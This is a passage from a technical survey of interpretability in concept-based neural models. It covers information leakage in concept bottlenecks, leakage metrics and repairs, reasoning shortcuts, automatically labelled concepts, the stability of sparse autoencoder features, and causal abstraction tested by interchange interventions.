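The paper states the inequality the other way round, as I(M;Y) ≥ I(M;G). Suppose the "size" variable is size + 0.01 × vertical position, the label still depends only on horizontal position, and the two positions are independent. The variable then reveals the vertical position exactly, but the leakage is zero because this doesn't help predict the label. If the tester had chosen "top half" as the label, the measured leakage would have been one bit.

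Zero leakage therefore shows only that the concepts do not help to predict the label that was tested. To show that they contain no information about G, leakage would have to be zero for every label that depends on G. The converse holds, because concepts that contain no information about G cannot help to predict anything that depends on G alone. Marconato and colleagues need this converse for their main conclusion, that aligned concepts do not leak.

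Marconato and colleagues also disagree with Marton Havasi and colleagues about what causes leakage. Havasi and colleagues considered a model with only the concepts "tail" and "fur", which should not help to tell cats from dogs, and blamed leakage on the use of continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues blame the failure to keep other factors out of the scores. They are right that continuous scores are not the cause in themselves, because a continuous score need not leak and a yes-or-no score can leak through its mistakes, as when the encoder overlooks fur only on dogs. But rounding scores to yes or no leaves much less room for extra information, so continuous scores are still an important practical risk, as Havasi and colleagues identified.

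### Scores for trained models

In most real tasks the label depends on the concepts too, so a tester has to subtract what the true concepts already explain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

where C is the true concepts, Ĉ the model's scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about the label. In the bank's bottleneck model, knowing an applicant's true income and debt leaves the decision open only for high-income applicants with a debt. They are a quarter of all applicants, and half of them have guarantors, so the remaining uncertainty is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits. The leaky scores remove all of it, and the leakage is 0.25 bits.

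Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two uncertainties by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. In tests with planted leaks, the leakage estimate generally fell as the leak shrank, most reliably with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Random forests often produced negative estimates, even though an amount of information cannot be negative. All the tests used artificial data, so the estimates may be less reliable on real tasks.

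Parisini and colleagues use two scores. The concepts-task score for concept i compares how informative the machine's concept ĉᵢ and the true concept cᵢ are about the label y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

For the bank, the true "no debt" provides 5% of the information in the decision and the leaky score provides 21%, so the concepts-task score is the difference, 0.16. The interconcept score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts in the same way, measuring how much more information the machine's concepts provide about each other than the true ones do. For the whole model, the concepts-task score is averaged over all concepts and the interconcept score over all pairs.

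These measures can disagree with that of Makonnen and colleagues. In one experiment, Parisini and colleagues trained models to learn two yes-or-no concepts and the label "concept 1 OR concept 2". The true concepts determine this label, so H(Y | C) is zero and so is the conditional measure, whatever the model does. Yet the models differed greatly:

- An independently trained model with rounded concepts had scores close to 0 or 1 for concept 1, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5.
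- A jointly trained model with λ = 1 was about as accurate on the concept, but its scores also formed groups according to the label and the other concept.
- With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the scores resembled the label more than the concept.

When the testers replaced the predicted concepts with true values one by one, accuracy rose steadily in the independently trained model, and the leakier models did worse. The conditional measure misses this leakage because the leaked information is about a concept that the model also predicts. A user who corrects concept 1 needs to know that its score also contains information about concept 2. The concepts-task score examines one concept at a time, so it would miss information available only from two scores together.

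Parisini and colleagues then tested whether their scores predict the effect of such corrections. They replaced all of a model's predicted concepts with the true values and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true concepts. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, two models identified every concept and label correctly but had different leakage scores. With the true values, one had no shortfall, while the other fell short by 67 percentage points and was right about a third of the time.

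Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. At the low end, on skin lesions, the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. The interconcept score's correlation with the shortfall was significant on five datasets. The concepts-task score consistently outperformed an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. Parisini and colleagues say the interconcept score did too, but on three datasets the older measure had a slightly higher correlation. The models compared differed mainly in λ, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so the scores may be worse at ranking models trained with the same λ.

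A model can respond well to corrections and still leak. Correcting every concept in the bank's model lowers its accuracy from 100% to 87.5%, but no head could be more accurate using only the true income and debt, so the shortfall is zero.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the scores for four kinds of concept model, and an energy-based one was almost perfect, with a concepts-task score of 0.0017 compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. It scored well because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the prediction even though they hardly leak.

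*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler check. The tester shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they contain no information about the image or the task, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts the task well, its concept scores must carry task information that does not come from the concepts they are named after. In the paper's tests, one model that learned its concepts without human labels leaked strongly because its head predicted the class from continuous concept scores.

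### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to study what causes leakage. One cause is weak supervision of the concepts. Leakage fell as they raised λ, and Makonnen and colleagues saw the same trend in a preliminary experiment. But leakage never reached zero, and training often failed at very high values of λ. On one artificial dataset with λ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy on the task.

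Leakage also arises because a representation can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a probability can hold much more. Models that used logits, an unbounded version of probabilities, leaked more than models that used probabilities, even at their best settings.

Missing concepts, like the guarantor in the bank's model, also cause leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed some concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Strong supervision reduced leakage, but task accuracy then fell because the models could no longer make up for the missing concepts.

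Finally, the head may be too simple for the task. Developers often choose a linear head because people can read its weights, but no linear head can compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true" from the true values. An encoder can get round this by distorting its scores:

| True concepts | Machine's scores | Sum | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.4 | 1.4 | yes |
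| 0, 1 | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

Every score rounds to the right value, and a head that adds the two scores and answers "yes" above 1.3 is always correct. The head is easy to read, but part of the reasoning has moved into the encoder, where nobody can see it. In experiments with linear heads, 7 of 9 comparisons showed more leakage on tasks that a linear head could not represent.

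### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives each concept far more room. For every input it produces two lists of numbers per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives a mixture:

p × ("present" list) + (1 − p) × ("absent" list)

When a user corrects the concept, p becomes 1 or 0 and the head receives only one of the lists. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, and their inventors presented them as a way to gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Parisini and colleagues dispute this claim. Training requires only that the lists allow a correct p, so the lists can also carry any amount of other information about the input.

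In their experiments, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the lists contained about the label, and was unrelated to concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result by the inventors, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts from a bird dataset barely affected the model's accuracy. Those concepts can hardly be the full reason for the model's output.

Stronger supervision reduces leakage in ordinary bottlenecks, but in embedding models it made each concept's list more informative about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues count all of this information as interconcept leakage, which seems too strict when the concepts are correlated in the data. A list that represents "red wing" better will then also predict related features better, even without leakage. Their interconcept score for ordinary bottlenecks subtracts this natural correlation, but their score for embedding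 models does not.

Parisini and colleagues also found a side effect of training with corrections, which developers use to make these models respond well to users. The model can learn to put more information about the label into whichever list matches the truth. Correcting "red wing" then improves the prediction partly because it gives the head the list with more information about the label, whatever that list contains about wings. They call this alignment leakage, where "alignment" means the match between a list and the true value, not between a concept and its name. It appeared on two of five datasets. Good performance after corrections is therefore weak evidence that an embedding model uses its concepts as people do.

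### Repairs and their cost

The simplest repair is to train the parts independently and round the concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction, and the models' leakage scores were close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even rounded concepts can leak, though less. Both findings can be right, because a rounded concept's mistakes may contain information about the label that an independently trained head has not learned to use. The repair lowers accuracy, and later designs try to recover some of the loss by modelling how the concepts depend on one another or by adding a separate channel for missing information.

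Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty during training. A small extra component predicts each score from the true concept, and the penalty grows with the difference between the predicted and the actual score. Any other information in the score makes it harder to predict, so training tends to remove it. They then measured how much the concept representations reveal about hidden factors of the image, beyond what the true concepts reveal. Each cell gives this share, followed by accuracy on the task:

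| Model | MPI3D (simple objects) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0%, 100.0% | 19.8%, 72.1% | 3.8%, 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1%, 99.9% | 18.5%, 73.8% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2%, 100.0% | 27.2%, 73.1% | 3.9%, 77.5% |
| Bottleneck with mild penalty | 10.7%, 92.7% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 3.4%, 78.3% |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0%, 24.9% | 17.6%, 70.5% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

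In the MPI3D task, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that describe other properties of the scene. Those concepts contain little information about shape, so nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's 99.9% accuracy must have come from leakage. The strong penalty removed the leakage, and the model then usually named the wrong shape. On CIFAR-10 the same penalty hardly reduced the measured leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely on such varied data.

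The measure also misses some leakage. On another set of simple shapes, the mild penalty reduced the share to 2.5%, but the model still got every label right. Models that pass on only sampled or rounded concepts got about 30% right. The hidden factors were the colours of the floor and walls, so the measure did not detect that the label itself had leaked.

A milder penalty may still be best for users who want to correct a model. Models with mild or medium penalties improved the most after corrections, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. Ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors after several corrections.

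Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the concepts before building the model by training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only a complex head is accurate, a linear head will encourage leakage. If none is accurate, concepts are probably missing. If no further labels are available, Parisini and colleagues would conclude that the data do not suit a concept-based approach.

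### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks this advice would rule out too many useful models. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need. For example, a model without the concept "scales" cannot reliably recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it preserves accuracy and lets users improve predictions by correcting concepts. The proposed way to encourage benign leakage is to also train the model to predict well when every concept has its true value.

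In the bank example, this training would favour a model with an extra, unnamed variable that records the guarantor. Correcting "no debt" would then leave the guarantor information intact, and the applicant would keep her loan. This is better than mixing the guarantor into the "no debt" score.

But it does not make the explanation complete. The concepts in a strict bottleneck fully explain its predictions even when other concepts are missing, so Espinosa Zarlenga is wrong to reply that this is impossible for any model, whether it leaks or not. If the bank's model used only true income and debt, it would make more mistakes, but those two facts would completely explain every decision. If it also used leaked information, they would explain its decisions only partly.

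Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, question whether this kind of leakage is safe even for corrections. They examine Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage. Sufficiency requires the extra channel to contain everything about the label that the input reveals and the concepts do not. Localisation requires information about each named concept to stay in that concept's score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can increase the average squared error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like. Their theorem does not cover models that satisfy both conditions exactly, but a trained model is unlikely to do so.

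Users also rarely correct every concept, since a model may have hundreds. Suppose the label is "exactly one of these two concepts is true" and the encoder always gets both concepts right or both wrong. Two mistakes cancel out, so the predicted label is always correct. A user who fixes only one of the mistakes makes the prediction wrong. This can happen without any leakage, and training for the case where all concepts are correct does not prevent it.

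Verghese and colleagues found such harm in practice, more often when the set of concepts was incomplete. They therefore added a penalty for any increase in error as corrections accumulate. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's objective, the penalty made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller while preserving concept and task accuracy.

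## How alignment is learned and measured

Concept labels link a model's variables to the concepts they are named after, but they are expensive to collect. Developers would rather train on inputs alone, or on inputs with the final answers, which they usually already have. Neither kind of data guarantees alignment without further assumptions.

### What unlabelled data leave open

Suppose a network sees many pictures of objects and has to work out, without labels, that they vary in colour and shape. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain the difficulty with a linear model, x = Bz + noise. Here z lists the hidden factors, x the measurements, and B the weights that connect them. For any rotation P,

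Bz = (BP)(Pᵀz)

so a model with the weights BP and the rotated factors Pᵀz predicts exactly the same measurements. If the factors are independent and follow the same bell curve, so do the rotated ones. No amount of data can then favour colour and shape over two mixtures of them.

Other distributions make the right axes easier to find. If colour and shape are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their combinations fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the two coordinates are no longer independent, so a linear method can find the right axes by looking for independent factors. But a flexible neural network can stretch each variable into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into an even spread. The new variables are as independent and evenly spread as the originals, even though each mixes colour and shape.

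In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee disentanglement without restrictions on the model or the data. Marconato and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because a model with readable concepts and a model with unreadable ones can be equally accurate on training and test data.

One remedy that Moran and Aragam describe is to restrict the model. For example, a researcher can assume that each hidden factor has at least two measurements that depend on no other factor, a pattern that rotation would destroy. The other is to use richer data. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume that each example comes with a class and that classes differ in the concepts they involve. If sharks involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles involve "shell" and "ocean", comparing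 the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts. Separating those two from each other takes another class, such as sardines, that involves only one of them.

Zheng and colleagues prove that a model can recover every hidden concept, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if there is enough variety among the classes. For continuous concepts, a smooth and invertible transformation must either always increase or always decrease, so the variables satisfy both D1 and D2. If only some concepts vary enough, the guarantee still covers those. The proof assumes that concepts are independent within a class, an assumption that would fail if larger sharks were also fiercer. Someone still has to find out which variable is "predator" and which end of its scale means "more".

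Language models get their variety from the many words that can come next in a text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts generate both a text x and its next word. If the possible next words are varied enough and the text nearly determines its concepts, then under some further conditions the model's internal state is approximately

f(x) = A log p(c | x) + b

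where p(c | x) lists the probability of every combination of concepts given the text, and A and b are fixed but unknown. Because A can mix the concepts, the theorem does not make any single neuron meaningful. It does give a reason to expect that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled texts, can find a concept in the state.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Correct final answers do not guarantee alignment either. If y = c₁ XOR c₂, y is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is true, and a model that reverses both concepts still always predicts y correctly. It turns (1,0) into (0,1), where y is still 1, and (1,1) into (0,0), where y is still 0.

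The loan formula has a similar weakness because it treats "no debt" and "guarantor" alike. Suppose a bank gives a model the formula and trains its concepts only on past decisions. The model can swap the two concepts and still approve exactly the right applicants, but its explanation for approving a debtor with a guarantor will be that she has no debt.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors reasoning shortcuts. In its main example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its model confuses the two without ever making a wrong decision. The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes, as in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The same model would mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on. Training data that cover every combination of concepts do not help, because the correct model and the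 confused one give the same answer on every example.

If the rule is known, we can count the shortcuts. A wrong assignment goes unnoticed if it maps every true combination of concepts to one with the same answer. For XOR, each of the four combinations can map to two combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, and 15 of them are wrong. The loan formula has three approved and five refused combinations, so there are 3³ × 5⁵ = 84,375 assignments, and all but one are wrong. The design of the model can greatly reduce these numbers. If a separate network reads each concept from its own document, the only shortcut left for XOR is to reverse both concepts, and the loan formula has no shortcuts.

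Many concept models also have to learn the rule, which allows many more shortcuts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) include a task where a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd or even. For a version with only a few digits, they count 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule and about 100,000 if it has to learn the rule as well.

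They also prove when shortcuts are impossible. If the count is zero for models that assign each combination of concepts with certainty, then every model that fits the data perfectly, including those that spread probability across combinations, has the intended concepts and rule. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts, which in turn determine the answer. It also assumes that spreading probability across concepts with different answers never makes the model more confident in an answer. Most of the designs they tested satisfy this last condition.

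Their lenient standard for "intended" accepts reordered or reversed concepts if the learned rule compensates, so the double reversal under XOR passes. This leniency makes sense when a person names the concepts after training, but in a model whose variables already have names, such a reordering or reversal would be a serious error.

Their experiments used F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Each cell gives the score for the final answers, followed by the score for the concepts:

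| Model | Sum of two digits | Odd or even sum | Scenes of simple objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.43 | 0.99, 0.25 |
| Bottleneck without concept labels | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.09 | 0.99, 0.19 |

The addition task has no shortcuts. When the model knows the rule, for instance, two threes must add up to six, which fixes the meaning of "3". The odd-or-even task requires knowing only whether each digit is odd or even, and most of the models merged many digits into a few concepts.

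Even a full set of concept labels did not solve the problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained bottlenecks on digit pairs that never put an even digit before an odd one, then tested them on pairs that did. The F1 score for the answers was 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with all of them. It reached 0.97 only when the head also trained on the true concepts. Less demanding remedies, such as making the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not improve the concepts or the rule, although one of them, contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered copies of an image alike, reduced the merging of digits.

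### How many labels alignment takes

Marconato and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, n yes-or-no concepts require up to 2ⁿ labelled examples if they are unaligned, compared with about n if they are aligned. This worst case assumes that the model may have scrambled the combinations of concepts in any way. If a language model encodes concepts linearly, as Liu and colleagues argue, a probe should need far fewer labels, because it has to learn only one weight for each dimension of the internal state.

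The alternative is to train for alignment from the start. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues knew of only one kind of concept-based model that did so explicitly, their own GlanceNets. A GlanceNet compresses an image into variables from which it can rebuild the image, but it predicts the answer from only some of them, the named concepts. Training with a moderate number of concept labels encourages each named variable to follow one factor and change steadily with it. The other variables can store the rest of the image, so the named ones do not have to. A GlanceNet also gives no answer when an image seems to contain concepts that were absent from training, because its variables may leak on such images.

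GlanceNets align their variables with the factors that generated the images, which may not be the user's own concepts. They also assume that people can change these factors independently, so they do not cover concepts that cause one another.

### What the measures miss

Concept accuracy, the usual measure, cannot detect leakage. Marconato and colleagues consider several alternatives. Linear DCI, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, fits a linear formula that predicts the human concepts from the machine's variables. It then checks whether each variable helps to predict only one concept. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of variable i's importance that goes to concept j, out of k concepts, the variable's score is

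Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

With two concepts, a variable scores 1 if all its importance is for one concept. It scores 0.53 if its importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between them, and 0 if the split is equal, as in a 45-degree rotation of colour and shape.

If the linear formula is accurate and every variable scores 1, both D1 and D2 hold. But the measure underrates variables that depend on a concept nonlinearly, such as the cube of colour. Some researchers replace the linear formula with a flexible model that can fit curves. The measure then no longer tests D2, because a variable that falls and then rises with colour still gets a perfect score.

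Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the two conditions separately. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score, which estimates how much a variable changes when one factor stays fixed and the others vary. A variable that never changes would also pass this test.

One suggested way to measure D2 is to change one factor at a time and compare distances. If two colours are further apart than another two, the machine's values for them should be too. A rank correlation measures how well the two orderings of distances agree. This test is stricter than D2. Take the colours 0, 0.6 and 1 and a variable equal to colour cubed, which gives 0, 0.216 and 1. The variable always rises with colour, which is enough for D2. But the closest colours are 0.6 and 1, while the closest values are 0 and 0.216, so the rank correlation is only 0.5.

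None of these measures suits cases where one concept causes another. In the heated metal example, a test of D1 could wrongly count the change of colour as contamination. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave better measures to future work.

Tests with people come closer to the name transfer game. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people to name sets of images that illustrated a learned concept and to pick out images that did not belong. Such tests show whether people find a concept coherent, but not whether they name it correctly, since "red" and "sporty" may fit the same images.

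### Labels from vision-language models

Many developers now get concept labels from vision-language models, which connect images with text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested three kinds of bottleneck model that do this:

- LaBo uses scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, directly as its concepts.
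- LF-CBM trains an image network to imitate CLIP's scores.
- VLG-CBM trains on yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, which also marks where in the image it found each concept.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary bottleneck on expert labels and a "naive" one on the answers of LLaVA-Phi3, a small general-purpose model. The Shapes3D dataset has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to predict whether a scene contains a red pill shape. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, and the task is to predict the recorded gender. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts. Every model used the same list of concepts as the experts, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results.

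The quality of the automatic labels varied greatly. Grounding DINO's labels for the birds had an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 against the experts' labels, but its precision on Shapes3D was 0.18. No labeller exceeded 0.32 on that dataset, perhaps because the models' training data included few such artificial scenes.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one on the true values and the other on the model's scores. The gap is the F1 score with the model's concepts minus the F1 score with the true ones. Repeating this for every ℓ from 1 to k gives

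LEAK = (average of max(gap, 0)) / (1 − average F1 with true concepts)

Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give F1 scores of 0.5 and then 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.7 and then 0.9. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1, so LEAK is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. A LEAK of 0 means the model's concepts were never more informative than the true ones.

In the results, concept AUC measures how well a concept's score separates images that have the concept from images that do not. Disentanglement is the flexible version of DCI:

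| Dataset | Model | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Naive | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Naive | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
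| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Naive | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Debole and colleagues conclude that predictive performance and concept quality are not strongly correlated, and their results support this. On CelebA, the model with expert labels had the best concepts but tied for the lowest answer score. Over all 15 rows, the correlation between answer F1 and concept AUC is about 0.3. They also state in the abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. This is true when quality is measured by leakage, which has a correlation of about −0.15 with concept AUC, but not when it is measured by disentanglement,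 which has a correlation of about 0.97.

Some AUC averages in the table are as low as 0.17, which is hard to interpret because guessing normally gives 0.5. Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute values. A model can also have a low LEAK score even when its concepts are poor. On the birds, LF-CBM had a LEAK of only 0.01, although its concepts barely matched their names and it predicted the species almost as well as the model with expert labels. The score was low because the true concepts predict the species so well that a model's concepts can hardly do better, even if they carry a lot of unrelated information.

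Newer vision-language models would probably give better labels than the small ones in this study. Better labels would not remove leakage, though, since even the model with expert labels scored 0.41 on CelebA.

### Features that get their names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without a predefined list of concepts, to rebuild another model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. A language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description to serve as the feature's name.

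In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored such names by detection. A judge, also a language model, receives a feature's name, 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not, and has to tell the two groups of passages apart. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and a quarter of the features scored below 0.62.

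The detection score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity on ordinary text. Like a concept label, it cannot distinguish between properties that usually occur together. A plausible name is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that features from language models with random, untrained weights can also get plausible names.

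Because sparse autoencoders learn without labels, a second training run may find a different dictionary. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, using larger dictionaries and a newer design, found much less agreement. On Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, two runs that differed only in the seed shared 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two such runs shared 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other. Some features without a counterpart still had good names. One that responded to common words in formal and legal language had a detection score of 0.91, although its closest match in the other run was mostly about punctuation.

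Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features were either stable, recurring in nearly every run, or unstable, recurring in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and fewer of them had perfect detection scores.

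Part of the difference between 30% and 75% arises because the studies count matches differently. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the directions that features add when rebuilding the state. Paulo and Belrose also compare the weights that detect each feature, and they count a match only if both comparisons give the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser and a stricter count.

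All three counts treat two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is at least about 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. A direction that mixes colour and shape equally would therefore match pure colour, with a cosine of 0.707. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions would typically be much further apart, but a match does not show that two features mean the same thing.

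Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the internal state in every run. Different runs seem to produce different axes for the same region, just as rotated factors fit the same data. The researchers also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed GPT-2's internal state almost as well as ordinary ones.

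A feature that recurs in every run may still have the wrong name. Liu and colleagues propose a test in which researchers train a linear probe on human-labelled examples of a concept and treat its performance as an upper bound for features found without labels. If the probe detects the concept well but no single feature does, the information is present but the dictionary has not isolated it.

### Whose vocabulary

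These concept labels all depend on how the labeler uses words. CelebA's concepts include "young" and "big lips", and a model that matches its labels perfectly has learned which faces the annotators considered young or big-lipped. When one language model names a feature and another scores the name, they may both use the words differently from the reader.

Alignment concerns one person's vocabulary, so crowd workers cannot supply a pathologist's concepts. Labels from online sources or language models may also omit a concept or blend several meanings of it. Marconato and colleagues therefore suggest training the model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a small number of labels from the user. The system could save the user effort by asking only about the least aligned concepts, but nobody yet knows how to estimate a concept's alignment without a full set of that user's labels.

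## Matching a whole model to a human account

Even when every concept in a model is labeled correctly, the labels do not show how the model combines the concepts. A network could compute the loan decision in at least two ways. It could first work out whether the applicant has security, meaning no debt or a guarantor, and then approve her if she also has a high income. Or it could work out "high income and no debt" and "high income and a guarantor" separately, and approve her if either is true. Both methods use the same three concepts and give the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so a tester has to interfere with the intermediate steps to find out which one the network uses.

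### Two routes to the same result

Researchers compare a network with a human account using *causal abstraction*, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The definition treats both the network and the human account as sets of variables, with an equation for each variable. The network's variables are its neurons, and the account has a few variables, such as "has security". An intervention overrides the equations of some variables and leaves the rest unchanged.

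The account fits the network if two routes always lead to the same result. On the first route, we intervene in the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the account's terms. On the second, we translate the intervention, carry it out in the account, and work out what follows there:

τ(network after intervention i) = account after intervention ω(i)

The map τ translates a state of the network into values for the account's variables, and the map ω translates an intervention on neurons into an intervention on those variables. Every state of the account must be the translation of some state of the network, and every intervention we want to make in the account must be the translation of some intervention on neurons.

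*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each of the account's variables. A *constructive* abstraction shows this by assigning each variable its own group of neurons. The groups cannot overlap, but some neurons may belong to none.

### Swapping a carry

Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, so they mostly use *interchange interventions*, which copy values from one run of the network into another. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result as the network's output for a *base* input when the chosen variables are set to the values they would have for a *source* input.

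Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example with two-digit addition. The account adds the ones digits, records whether there is a carry, and then adds the tens digits and the carry:

| Input | Ones digit | Carry | Tens digit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 27 + 64 | 1 (from 7 + 4 = 11) | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 91 |
| Source: 18 + 11 | 9 (from 8 + 1 = 9) | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 29 |
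| Base with the source's carry | 1 | 0 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 81 |

To test a network, we run it on both sums, copy the activity that supposedly represents the carry from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. An output of 81 supports the account, because 81 is the wrong answer to 27 + 64 and we would have no particular reason to expect it from a network that had only memorised its sums.

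*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the account's. A perfect fit requires an accuracy of 1 over all pairs and all the account's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses lower values to measure an approximate fit.

The accuracy needs a baseline. If the ones digits are random, 45 of their 100 combinations produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time, and in those cases the swap should change nothing. Copying a neuron that has no effect would therefore score 50.5%, and an accuracy of 60% would be weak evidence that the neuron represents the carry.

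A network may also spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the translation map describe a layer's activity in new coordinates. The tester swaps some of these coordinates and translates the result back into neuron activity. A method called distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs after the swaps match the account's. (Papers call this an "alignment map", but it has nothing to do with whether a concept means what its name says.)

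### Aligned causal abstraction

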